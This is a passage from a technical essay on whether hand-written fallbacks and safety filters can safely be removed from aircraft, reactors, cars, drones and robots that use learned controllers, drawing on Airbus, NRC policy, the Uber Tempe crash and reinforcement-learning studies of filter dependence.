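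The evidence for the change came from design reviews, failure analysis, software testing to the strictest civil standard, simulators with real flight computers and, finally, flight tests. Briere and colleagues insist that having a second type of computer did not justify writing worse software for the first. They also predicted that dissimilar computers and airline experience would "probably ease" the removal of the last mechanical controls, but did not say how many hours would be enough.

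The first removal came a year later on the A340-600, when Airbus made the rudder fully electrical. Airbus replaced the mechanical link with a separate electrical path from the pedals to the rudder. This path has its own small generator, driven by a hydraulic motor, so it still works if the aircraft's normal electrical supply fails. Airbus later made the electrical rudder standard on the A330 and A340.

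On the A380, Airbus then extended this backup to the whole aircraft and replaced the trim wheel with switches. According to *A380 Flight Controls overview* (Le Tron, 2007), three primary computers (PRIMs) normally fly the aircraft, and three simpler secondary computers back them up. If all six fail, a backup control module with two gyroscopes and analogue electronics reads the pilot's controls, works out commands for pitch, roll and yaw, and drives the actuators directly. It also damps the aircraft's pitching and yawing, which the A320's cables cannot do.

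Airbus also replaced one of the three hydraulic systems with two electrical ones, using actuators that carry their own electric pumps. One of these actuators first flew on an A320 in 1992. Another flew for about 200 hours on an A340 between 2000 and 2002. The A380 also made a test flight with the hydraulic pumps depressurised.

*Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, 2006) takes the A380's system as the baseline for the A350. The A350 also has an electrical last backup, though the backup's control module is reportedly digital. If so, the backup can no longer be independent by having no software, and its software and hardware must instead differ enough from those in the main computers.

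### What the last backup is for

Rules for large airliners require any combination of failures that would cause a catastrophe to be "extremely improbable", which in practice means no more than one in a billion flight hours. A separate rule says that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is. By 2006 Airbus's fly-by-wire family had flown more than 40 million hours. At one per billion hours, we would expect 0.04 catastrophes, so even a record with no catastrophes could not have confirmed that the aircraft met the target. Every aircraft in the total also had some mechanical backup.

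The argument for removing the cables therefore depended mainly on the design of the computers and their power supplies. The hours in service mattered because they revealed faults that the designers had missed.

The last backup is meant to keep the aircraft flying while the crew reset the computers or restore electrical power (Traverse, 2003). Airbus designs the rest of the system so that crews should almost never need this backup, and does not count it when calculating risk for certification. The company could therefore have removed it from every model without changing the calculated risk.

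This is the strongest argument in the record for removing a fallback. If the primary system meets the target alone, the last backup protects against a mistake in the calculation, and it may cost more than that protection is worth. Airbus nevertheless paid to design a new backup each time it removed an old one.

### When every computer of one type failed

By 2006, at least two Airbus aircraft in airline service had lost all their computers of one type. On an A320, the air conditioning failed, the temperature rose and both ELACs shut down. Traverse and colleagues report that a batch of these computers contained a component whose temperature range did not quite meet the specification. On an A340, a very unusual hardware failure in one component temporarily disabled all three PRIMs, until a reset restored them. In both cases, the aircraft still had the other type of computer.

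Two events in 40 million hours is a rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, fifty times the target rate for catastrophes. Losing all the main computers would not have been catastrophic every time, and two events give only a rough estimate. But an aircraft with only one type of computer and no other backup would have had little chance of meeting the target. Even a long record can fail to reveal a fault like the A320's, which might not have appeared in millions of hours of flight at normal temperatures.

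A simpler backup may lack functions the crew needs. In 2020 a China Airlines A330 lost all three primary computers while landing at Taipei's Songshan airport. According to the Aviation Safety Network, the spoilers, automatic brakes and thrust reversers did not work, and the crew stopped the aircraft by manual braking about 30 feet from the end of the runway. None of the 87 people on board was hurt. According to the Taiwanese investigators, cited in *A real-world Byzantine failure* (Daniels, 2021), the command and monitoring channels were not synchronised closely enough, so the cross-check that protects the aircraft from a faulty computer shut down all three.

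The A320's mechanical backup has also been needed in flight. In February 2018 an instructor and students were practising landings at Tallinn when their aircraft lost both elevators, damaged its engines on the runway and climbed away. FlightGlobal reports that the aircraft reached 1,590 feet, dived at nearly 26 degrees nose-down and came within about 600 feet of the ground. The instructor still had electrical control of roll, but he could control pitch only with the engines and the trim wheel. He recovered by adding thrust and trimming the tailplane.

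Removing the trim wheel because its use was calculated to be extremely improbable would have left the pilot with only thrust to control pitch. The accident is only partly an argument for keeping the wheel, though. *Smartlynx A320 at Tallinn on Feb 28th 2018, runway excursion* (AeroInside, 2019) reports the Estonian investigators' finding that both ELACs lost pitch control because of an intermittent fault in the tailplane actuator's override mechanism. That mechanism is there to let the pilot's trim wheel override the computers, so part of the backup's own equipment helped cause the emergency in which the crew needed it.

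The A380's most serious test came on 4 November 2010, when an engine burst shortly after take-off and the debris cut around 650 wires. Airbus credits the crew and the mixture of hydraulic and electrical power for the safe return, and says that the autopilot and the protections against dangerous manoeuvres kept working. This is the manufacturer's account, and it doesn't establish that an aircraft with three hydraulic systems would have crashed. It does support replacing a hydraulic system with a different kind of system and routing the power supplies apart from each other, but not flying with fewer power supplies, since so much equipment was lost at once.

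### Reactors and the diverse backup

Nuclear regulators have written rules for when a plant may operate without a dissimilar backup. A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down and starts emergency cooling. It has several redundant channels, but if all of them run the same software, one programming error could disable them together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was less concerned about older analogue systems, because they ran no software and combined fewer functions.

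In 1993 the NRC adopted a policy requiring applicants to assume that a common-cause failure would happen and to work through each accident in the plant's safety analysis on that assumption. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse means of performing that function or a different function that would be adequate. The backup could be lower grade than the main system, as long as it was good enough for the job and unlikely to fail from the same cause. Operators also needed independent displays and manual controls in the main control room.

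The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was flexible about what the backup was made of. Its staff had wanted the manual controls to be hardwired, but the commissioners treated this as guidance to apply case by case. Airbus later made a similar choice about its own backup when it replaced cables with separately powered electronics.

In 2022 the NRC's staff asked for more room. Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation*, proposed letting applicants use risk analysis to show that even a highly important safety system needed no diverse automatic backup. The Commission approved this with edits in May 2023. Veil (2023), in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control*, sets out the revised policy, and the staff's review guidance followed in the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19*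 (2024). For each common-cause failure, an applicant now has these options:

- Show that the failure is not significant to the plant's risk.
- Show that other design techniques or safeguards can reasonably prevent it or limit its effects, with stronger proof for greater risks.
- Provide a diverse means, automatic or manual, that can act in time.

If the failure is significant and the other measures are not shown to be adequate, the diverse means remains compulsory.

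A proven record plays almost no part in this kind of removal. Dorman writes that there is still too little experience to estimate the probability of a digital common-cause failure reliably. For highly important systems, the staff will therefore not accept a calculation that good design has made the failure rare enough. They expect applicants to assume a pessimistic probability and calculate how much the plant's risk increases.

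To take invented numbers, suppose that an event needing the digital system happens once in ten years, and analysts assume that a shared fault disables the system on one such occasion in a thousand. If nothing else could protect the reactor core, the fault would add 10⁻⁴ damaged cores per year. If other equipment or the operators would prevent the damage 999 times in 1,000, it would add only 10⁻⁷. The applicant can leave out the diverse automatic backup because of this other protection, and the calculation doesn't include how reliably the software has worked so far.

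The manual controls were the most contested part. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, wanted risk analysis to apply to them too. The staff refused because without independent controls, operators could not shut down or cool the reactor by hand if the digital system failed. The Commission kept the requirement in its final text but allowed applicants to propose a different approach if the plant's design is as safe. An applicant could therefore leave diverse controls out of the control room by demonstrating equivalent safety some other way.

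### Applying the precedent to a learned controller

Airbus replaced each last backup with another, so it only had to show that the new arrangement was at least as good as the old one. It never had to show that *r*, the accident rate of the primary alone, was acceptable in practice. An operator who wants to fly a network without a backup therefore cannot rely on Airbus's argument.

The aircraft history supports replacing a hand-written fallback that has become a burden. On our delivery drone, a parachute with its own battery and a simple sensor to trigger it might replace the hover-and-land routine. The change could save memory on the main computer, and the parachute would still work if that computer failed. But the parachute would be worse in a strong wind or over a road, so the operator would have to compare the two backups where the drone flies.

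Replacing the fallback with a second neural network is harder to defend on this precedent. The ELACs and SECs have different processors, designers and specifications. Two networks can run on different chips but be trained on the same recordings or simulator. If neither was trained on examples of a drone with a cracked propeller, both may fail when a propeller cracks. Airbus's engineers could also check each computer against a written description of what it should do, but neural networks usually have no such description.

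Advocates of removal can draw a better argument from the reactor policy. A small drone over an empty field may need no fallback if its operator can show that the worst crash would hurt nobody. That argument would apply from the drone's first day of service, but it would no longer apply once the drone flew over a town, regardless of how many hours it had flown.

Traverse's ideas for AI in the cockpit are more cautious. In May 2026 he outlined three roles: an adviser that helps with radio messages and documents, a virtual co-pilot that can land the aircraft if the crew are incapacitated, and a "savior" that devises a solution to an exceptional emergency. None of these roles gives AI routine control of the aircraft, and he put a question mark after the level of design assurance he suggested for each.

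## The case that the fallback does more harm than good

Some engineers would switch off or remove a fallback even if the learned controller had no record, because they think the fallback makes the machine less safe. Their argument is about *sh* in the earlier inequality, the rate of needless takeovers multiplied by the chance that one causes an accident. If *sh* is large enough, removing the fallback lowers the risk even when the learned controller is mediocre.

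### How a fallback can cause an accident

The most familiar complaint is that a crude fallback intervenes when nothing is wrong. The *Collision Avoidance Assist* chapter of Tesla's owner's manual warns that debris, or a vehicle only partly in the way, can cause "inappropriate or untimely braking" by the car's automatic emergency braking. The driver behind then has to react to a stop that makes no sense.

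A fallback can also respond to a real emergency with the wrong remedy. The car in the earlier example travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Suppose a box falls off a lorry 25 metres ahead. The fallback can only brake, and it needs 33 metres to stop, so the car hits the box at 10 metres per second. If the next lane is empty, the primary could steer around the box instead. Moving 2 metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes 0.9 seconds, during which the car covers 18 of the 25 metres. The takeover counts as needless because the primary would have avoided the box, and *h*, the chance that a needless takeover causes an accident, is close to 1 here.

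Another complaint is that two controllers on one machine may interfere with each other. The brakes may receive two different commands at once, or one system's sensors may disturb the other's. Robots have a related problem when control passes between separate programs. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes conventional humanoid robots as using separate controllers to walk, stop, stabilise, reach and grasp, and calls the handoffs between them slow and brittle.

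Hand-written rules may also limit how well the machine can perform. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Ashok Elluswamy (2026), who leads Tesla's AI team, gives the example of a puddle on a two-way road. One rule is to avoid puddles and another is to stay out of the oncoming lane. The right choice depends on whether a car is coming and how far ahead the road is visible, and he argues that independent rules can't determine it. He is talking about the main driving software, but a fallback that enforced the lane rule would also stop the car from going around the puddle when the oncoming lane is clear. The argument has less force against a fallback that checks only whether the car can still stop in time.

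Finally, a fallback adds code and equipment whose faults can cause accidents. A fault in the trim wheel's override mechanism helped cause the A320 accident at Tallinn. Some researchers hope to avoid all these problems by training a network until it needs no safety filter.

### What Tesla and Figure removed

Both companies have announced that a neural network replaced a large body of hand-written control code. That code was the primary controller, so the announcements are not examples of removing a fallback.

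Tesla made the change in early 2024 with version 12 of Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software. Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* (2024) quotes the release notes, in which one network replaces "over 300k lines of explicit C++ code" for driving on city streets. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla completed the switch at the end of September 2024.

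*A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025) gives three reasons to prefer a learned controller as the primary one. Programmers found it hard to write down what people want from a driver, such as how early to brake for an obstacle at different speeds. Separate perception and planning modules lost information at the interface between them, especially about uncertainty. The running time of branching code also varies, whereas a single network takes a predictable time to produce each command. These reasons do not show that an independent emergency brake does harm.

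Tesla's cars still have such a brake. According to the manual, automatic emergency braking is enabled every time the car starts, and a driver can switch it off only for the current drive. It yields to a driver who steers sharply, accelerates hard, or presses and releases the brake pedal. Years earlier, in reply to a regulator's inquiry, Tesla said it chose the braking interventions to minimise the risk of blocking a driver's evasive manoeuvre. The manual does not specify whether the emergency brake can override Full Self-Driving.

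Customers who use Full Self-Driving must supervise it, so the human driver remains a fallback. Elluswamy said in February 2026 that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had begun carrying the public without safety monitors, which means the fallback Tesla has clearly removed is a human one.

In the same talk he showed that Tesla's cars travel at least twice as far between collisions on Full Self-Driving as under manual control. In customers' cars a driver supervises the network, so that figure does not give *r*, the accident rate of the primary alone. His chart also showed that, among people driving manually, those with Tesla's active safety features had fewer collisions than those without. The two groups may have driven on different roads, but this comparison favours keeping a protective layer.

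A learned fallback can also take over needlessly. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving* reports that Tesla's learned controller can now act as a fallback, taking control from a human driver if a collision is imminent and emergency braking "may not be enough". It can then steer as well as brake, which is what the car needed when the box fell off the lorry. But Electrek points out that needless steering is more dangerous than needless braking, and says it has documented the same generation of software swerving towards a ditch.

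Figure, a robotics company, introduced its Helix 02 system for humanoid robots in 2026. The lowest layer, System 0, is a neural network with 10 million parameters that keeps the robot balanced and sends commands to its joints 1,000 times a second. Two slower networks above it interpret the scene and choose the movements. Figure trained System 0 on more than 1,000 hours of human movement, using over 200,000 parallel simulated environments. The company says System 0 replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written C++.

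The old code controlled the robot's whole body, so this change also replaced the primary controller. Figure's announcement doesn't mention a monitor, fallback or emergency stop, either kept or removed. In its main demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, with 61 actions and no human help. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure published no error rates and did not say how many attempts the video took. The demonstration is good evidence that a learned primary controller can coordinate walking and handling objects, but it can't show how often the robot would have needed a fallback.

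### How US rules test for needless braking

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has decided that automatic emergency braking is worth requiring on all light vehicles built from September 2029. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) clarified the rule after carmakers asked for changes. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, by the US law firm Nelson Mullins, reports that in March 2026 the government was preparing to propose a two-year delay.

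The rule includes two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those road crews lay across trenches, 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick. In the other, it passes between two vehicles without being on course to hit either. In both tests, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires the system to add less than 0.25 g to any braking by the driver, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object.

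The limit controls *h* more than *s*. Suppose a car on a motorway brakes for no reason, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the first car brakes at 0.25 g, or about 2.5 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by 2.8 metres in that time. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by 7.9 metres, and the second car is closing at more than 10 metres per second when its driver reacts. A system can therefore pass despite a brief, gentle false alarm, which is unlikely to cause a crash.

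An operator can learn little from a pass about how often the system brakes needlessly on real roads, because the track is dry and clear and the tests cover only two known causes of false alarms. A car that braked hard needlessly once in every 10,000 kilometres, because of low sun or an odd shadow, would almost certainly pass. To estimate *s*, an operator needs detailed records from the road.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

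Uber acted on the interference argument in its self-driving test cars, and one of them killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving system. Volvo had fitted it with City Safety, which warns the driver of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond. City Safety worked when a person drove but switched off automatically whenever Uber's system took control. The companies gave two reasons. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so the signals were likely to interfere with each other. Volvo also had not designed the brake module to choose between commands from two systems.

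Uber's system had its own emergency braking, with restrictions meant to prevent false alarms. If avoiding a collision would take more than 7 metres per second squared of braking, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second squared each second, the system held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this "action suppression". If the danger remained after that second, the system braked as hard as those limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to intervene, but the system did not alert them when the one-second delay began.

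At 9:58 that evening, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car was approaching at about 44 mph. The table compares what Uber's system did with what City Safety would have done, according to simulations Volvo ran afterwards.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Volvo's system, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | |
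| 5.2 to 2.7 | Lidar (laser ranging) switches between "other" and "vehicle" | |
| 2.6 | Lidar classifies her as a bicycle | |
| 2.5 | Predicts that the bicycle will continue along the next lane | Warns the driver |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's path; plans to steer around her | |
| 1.4 | | Starts braking |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; holds back braking for one second | |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
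| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph | |

Uber's system tracked the woman for more than five seconds without predicting that she would cross. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated a moving person as a new object that was standing still.

The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video, until about a second before the impact. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to avoid the crash. It gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

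Uber's precautions against false alarms also prevented most of the slowing that its system could have achieved by braking. Based on the speeds in the NTSB's timeline, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the system recognised the emergency. By a rough calculation, braking at once within Uber's limits would have cut the impact speed only from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph, because the braking could build up only slowly. With the faster build-up that Uber adopted later, the car would have hit her at a little over 20 mph.

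### What Volvo's system would have done

Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, with different walking speeds and angles. In 17 of them, City Safety slowed the car enough for her to get out of its way. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

These are the manufacturer's results, and they assume perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walks in a straight line at a steady speed. City Safety's stated range for pedestrians also ended at 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when the braking would have begun. Track tests broadly support the results, though. Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, drove a standard XC90 at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it. Euro NCAP found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment could avoid an adult pedestrian at up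 to 37 mph.

We can use these numbers to estimate how harmful City Safety would have had to be to justify Uber's decision to disable it. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles. If we count the crash as one true demand in that distance and take *q*, the chance that the fallback fails, as 3 in 20, City Safety would have prevented 0.85 crashes per 560,000 miles. To cancel that benefit, its needless braking would have had to cause an equally serious crash every 660,000 miles. If one needless stop in 1,000 caused such a crash, City Safety would have had to brake needlessly every 660 miles.

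The estimate rests on a single crash, and choosing the route where it happened makes true demands look more common than they were. If they were ten times rarer, one needless stop every 6,600 miles would have been enough, which is more plausible for an early system with radar interference. But one in 1,000 is a pessimistic figure for the share of stops that kill someone. Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't say how many of those 25 followed needless braking, and none of these figures can be used to work out *s* or *h* separately.

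The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of safety and increased the risk of testing on public roads by deactivating Volvo's systems "without replacing their full capabilities". Uber's own braking was weaker than Volvo's and did nothing to reduce the severity of a crash it could not prevent.

The crash is only an indirect test of hand-written fallbacks, because the NTSB's report does not describe how much of City Safety consisted of hand-written rules and how much, such as the recognition of pedestrians, came from training. Uber's restrictions on braking, by contrast, were explicit rules that somebody had chosen. The crash does show the value of a second system that works independently. City Safety did not depend on Uber's classifications, so it could have braked while Uber's system was still reclassifying the pedestrian.

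### When interference can be fixed

Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, with Volvo's warning and emergency braking switched on. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber had moved its radars to a frequency that did not interfere with Volvo's, and the two companies had agreed which system would have priority, depending on the circumstances, when both commanded the brakes. Both conflicts were real, but neither required Uber to disable the fallback permanently.

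Uber also stopped suppressing its own emergency braking and let it brake to reduce the force of a crash it couldn't prevent. The company reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms. This result favors keeping a fallback active, but by then Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph. False alarms could be more frequent at 45 mph, where a system has to assess hazards from further away.

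Uber's improved software might have prevented the Tempe crash without a fallback. In Uber's simulation, its September 2018 software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked in time. But Uber made that version after it knew what had gone wrong. Before the crash, City Safety could have compensated for a weakness that Uber had not yet corrected.

Any priority rule trades missed hazards against needless stops. Suppose each of two systems misses one hazard in ten and brakes needlessly once in 1,000 hours, and that their errors are independent. If either system can apply the brakes, the car misses only one hazard in 100 but brakes needlessly twice in 1,000 hours. If both have to agree, needless stops almost disappear, but the car misses 19 hazards in 100. NVIDIA's arbitration between two driving stacks involves a similar compromise. In town, failing to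 brake for a pedestrian is more likely to kill someone than braking needlessly, so letting either system brake is generally the better rule.

Disabling the fallback makes more sense when its only response is wrong for the task, as with a ground-avoidance system during landing. The US braking standard similarly lets carmakers have emergency braking switch off in low-range four-wheel drive, when the driver selects a towing mode, or when another vehicle system would have a "negative ancillary impact" on it. Uber's radar conflict looks like an example of the last exception. That exception does not require the other system to supply the protection that the car loses, though the Tempe crash is a reason to require it.

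If engineers can't yet resolve a conflict, they can also restrict the machine until they do. Uber could have kept its cars on a closed track, or at the 25 mph it later adopted, while it worked on the radars and the brake module. The drawback would have been a slower and more expensive project.

The falling box is a harder problem because the fallback and the primary both detect the danger, but only the primary responds correctly. An obvious remedy, withholding emergency braking whenever the primary has a workable plan to steer clear, would have delayed braking in Tempe. Uber's system had such a plan 1.5 seconds before the impact, but by 1.2 seconds it was no longer possible. City Safety would have started braking between those two times. Deferring to the plan would have made it start about 0.2 seconds later, some four metres closer to the woman.

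## Whether a controller trained with a fallback is safe without it

Before the Tempe crash, Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software drove, so the software could not have come to rely on it. But engineers often train learned controllers with a fallback or safety filter already running, because this prevents crashes during training and keeps the learner from wasting time in states it cannot recover from. The resulting network may control the machine well only when a fallback is present.

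In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) call a controller dependent if it needs the fallback to behave safely and do its job once deployed. The earlier calculation includes the factor *k* because of this dependence. Researchers can test for dependence in simulation by running the same trained network with the fallback on and then off.

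### How a network comes to depend on its fallback

The earlier drone is 10 metres up and descending at 8 metres per second, with a filter that makes it brake at 2.75 metres per second squared or more. If the network proposes not to brake during training, the filter raises the braking to 2.75, and the network receives the reward for a controlled descent. It would have received the same reward for proposing 2.75 itself, because the drone would have moved in the same way. The learning algorithm adjusts the network according to these rewards, so training does not favour the safe proposal. Without the filter, if the network kept proposing not to brake, the drone would hit the ground in 1.25 seconds.

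This problem is called action aliasing because many different proposals lead to one executed action. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) reports an extreme case in which three simulated robots moved among four obstacles. Once the filter was removed, controllers trained with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, collided in 98.3 per cent of episodes. Controllers trained with another algorithm, which stays closer to the actions in its training data, collided in 8.0 per cent.

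The filter also keeps the network away from dangerous states, so the network gets no training in leaving them. The training data contained no crowded near-collisions, and with 16 robots in the same simulation, both kinds of controller collided in every episode.

### Charging the network for each correction

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter changes a command. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, use

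*r*′ = *r* − *w*‖*u*_proposed − *u*_executed‖²,

where *r* is the ordinary reward and *w* sets the weight of the penalty. With *w* = 1, our drone's proposal not to brake costs 2.75², or about 7.6 points. A proposal to brake at 2 costs about 0.6, and a proposal of 2.75 costs nothing. The drone still moves in the same way in all three cases, but the learning algorithm now has a reason to prefer the safe proposal.

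In theory, any positive weight on the penalty is enough. A perfectly trained network never triggers the filter, because it can get the same motion without a penalty by proposing the safe command itself. Real training is imperfect, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that nothing guarantees a safe network at the end. The penalty also doesn't reward a safety margin. A network that aims for exactly 2.75 will sometimes output 2.7, which incurs almost no penalty while the filter is there to correct it.

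Neural Simplex, described earlier, avoids the aliasing in another way, because it trains the network on the simulated outcome of each rejected command.

### Hamilton's 880 controllers

Hamilton and colleagues trained controllers for three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking it in three. They compared four kinds of runtime assurance, two learning algorithms and several ways of using the fallback in training, including not using it, for a total of 88 combinations. They trained each combination from 10 random seeds, which set the network's starting values and the random events in training, and tested every trained network 100 times with the fallback and without it.

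In the docking tasks, the spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from its target and has to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. The fallback enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches, from about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres. In some settings, the network also receives a penalty of a thousandth of the docking reward for each time step in which the fallback intervenes.

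Dependence on the fallback was clearest in two-dimensional docking when the fallback simulated its own recovery during flight. Networks trained without the penalty docked in 92 per cent of tests with the fallback and 34 per cent without it. Training with the penalty narrowed the gap, to 73 per cent with the fallback and 46 per cent without it. In three dimensions, networks trained with the penalty did about as well without the fallback (92 per cent) as with it (89 per cent). Pendulum networks trained with this penalty, or with none, succeeded in every test, with or without the fallback.

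Hamilton and colleagues therefore conclude that controllers sometimes become dependent on the fallback. Within a single setting, some seeds produced dependent networks and others did not. An operator cannot infer from the training method that a particular network is independent, and has to test that network before removing the fallback and again after any retraining.

The success rates also don't show all of the dependence, because a network can finish its task alone and still need the fallback to stay within the safety limits. With a different fallback, which uses a region computed in advance, the networks trained without a penalty docked in 85 per cent of tests with the fallback and 83 per cent without it. But with the fallback off, they broke the safety limits about 155 times in an average flight of 230 steps. Networks trained with the penalty broke them about once in 703 steps.

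Another training method records the fallback's command as if the network had chosen it. This worked badly with one of the two algorithms. Pendulum networks trained this way stayed within the limits for all 200 steps with the fallback, but for only 65 steps on average without it.

Across all the experiments, the networks that did best without a fallback were usually those trained without one and with a penalty for breaking the rules. If a machine will never have a fallback, this is a reason to train its controller without one. Training this way only works in a simulator, where a crash does no damage.

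### How large the penalty has to be

Hamilton and colleagues left the size of the penalty to future work. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied it on a simulated Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadcopter, which had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The drone earned up to one point for each of 250 commands, depending on how close it was to the path. The permitted area was 5 per cent smaller than the path, so the drone could not follow the path exactly without leaving the area. Its filter planned 20 steps ahead. The researchers trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting points.

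| Training | Average score with the filter | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, *w* = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, *w* = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, *w* = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, *w* = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The network that performed best with the filter was close to useless without it. An engineer who tuned *w* for performance with the filter always on would choose 1 and never see the problem. A weight of 10 lowers the score by less than 2 per cent and appears to remove the network's dependence on the filter.

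The average is misleading, though. At *w* = 10 the standard deviation of the scores rose from 14 with the filter to 50 without it. No flight can score more than 250, so a spread that wide means some flights went very badly. The score also includes no deduction for leaving the permitted area. Without the filter, every version broke the limits, but heavier penalties led to fewer violations. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay even when the network has trained with a penalty.

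### CBF-RL, a method designed for removal

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) aim to train a network that works without its filter. CBF stands for control barrier function, the technical name for the margin *h* in the earlier account of safety filters. The robots are humanoids, whose noisy sensors and limited computing power make a filter hard to run in the field, so the filter runs only in simulation. Because it has a single constraint, a short formula gives the corrected command, and the filter needs little enough computation to run in 4,096 simulations at once.

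The main comparison uses a simple robot that must cross a two-dimensional space to reach a goal. The distance to the nearest obstacle or wall is *h*, and the filter limits the robot's speed towards it to α*h*. If α is 2 per second and the robot is half a metre from an obstacle, it can approach the obstacle at no more than 1 metre per second. If the controller proposes approaching at 1.5 metres per second, the filter reduces that speed to 1 metre per second and leaves the sideways motion unchanged.

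The network also pays a penalty for the proposal:

min(∇*h*·*v* + α*h*, 0) + exp(−‖*v* − *v*_safe‖²/σ²) − 1,

where *v* is the proposed velocity, *v*_safe is the filter's version, and ∇*h* points directly away from the obstacle. The "min" term is the amount by which the proposal breaks the limit, −0.5 in the example. The rest depends on the size of the correction and can never fall below −1, which keeps it from swamping the training. With σ = 0.5, as in the experiment, it comes to −0.63. The researchers multiplied the total by 100, so this one proposal would cost 113 points, while a step straight towards the goal at full speed earns 20.

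They tested the results in 1,000 random environments and counted how often the robot reached its goal.

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

With the filter on, the networks in the top two rows are almost indistinguishable. Without it, the network trained with the filter alone fails in 61.3 per cent of environments, compared with 48.6 per cent for a network trained with neither the filter nor the penalty. The latter fails because the task is hard for it, so comparing the two helps to separate dependence on the filter from incompetence.

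The penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The gap between 92.7 and 91.9 per cent is eight environments in 1,000, which could easily be chance. Training with the filter seems to have helped more when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion. With the filter removed, the network trained with the penalty and the filter succeeded in 91.7 per cent of these environments, compared with 87.6 per cent for the one trained with the penalty alone.

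CBF-RL greatly reduces a controller's dependence on the filter, but removing the filter still raised even the best network's failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent, so a machine that can run the filter is safer with it.

The team then trained networks for a Unitree G1 humanoid and ran them on the real robot with no filter. In one test, the operator's velocity command would have taken the robot into an obstacle, but the robot changed its velocity to avoid the obstacles, which it located with a camera. For stairs, *h* was the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the next riser, to train the robot not to catch its toes. The robot had no camera view of the stairs and relied on sensing its own joints and motion. It climbed steps 30 centimetres high, on which a network trained without the filter and penalty stumbled, and it also climbed concrete stairs outdoors.

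These are good results for a robot that would otherwise have had no filter, but they do not include a failure rate. The researchers compared the robot with one trained in the ordinary way, not with the same network plus a working filter. The humanoid tests therefore do not show how much safety the robot lost by running without the filter.

A newer method has the network imitate a controller whose commands have already passed through the filter. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, this eliminated collisions among the three robots after the filter was removed. With 16 robots, a number the networks had not trained for, collisions still occurred in 2 to 13 per cent of episodes. Weighting the ordinary reward more heavily relative to imitation raised the share of robots reaching their goals from 93.2 to as much as 97.9 per cent. This change caused no collisions among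 three robots but increased collisions among 16, which testing only under training conditions would not have revealed.

### Training for a filter that stays

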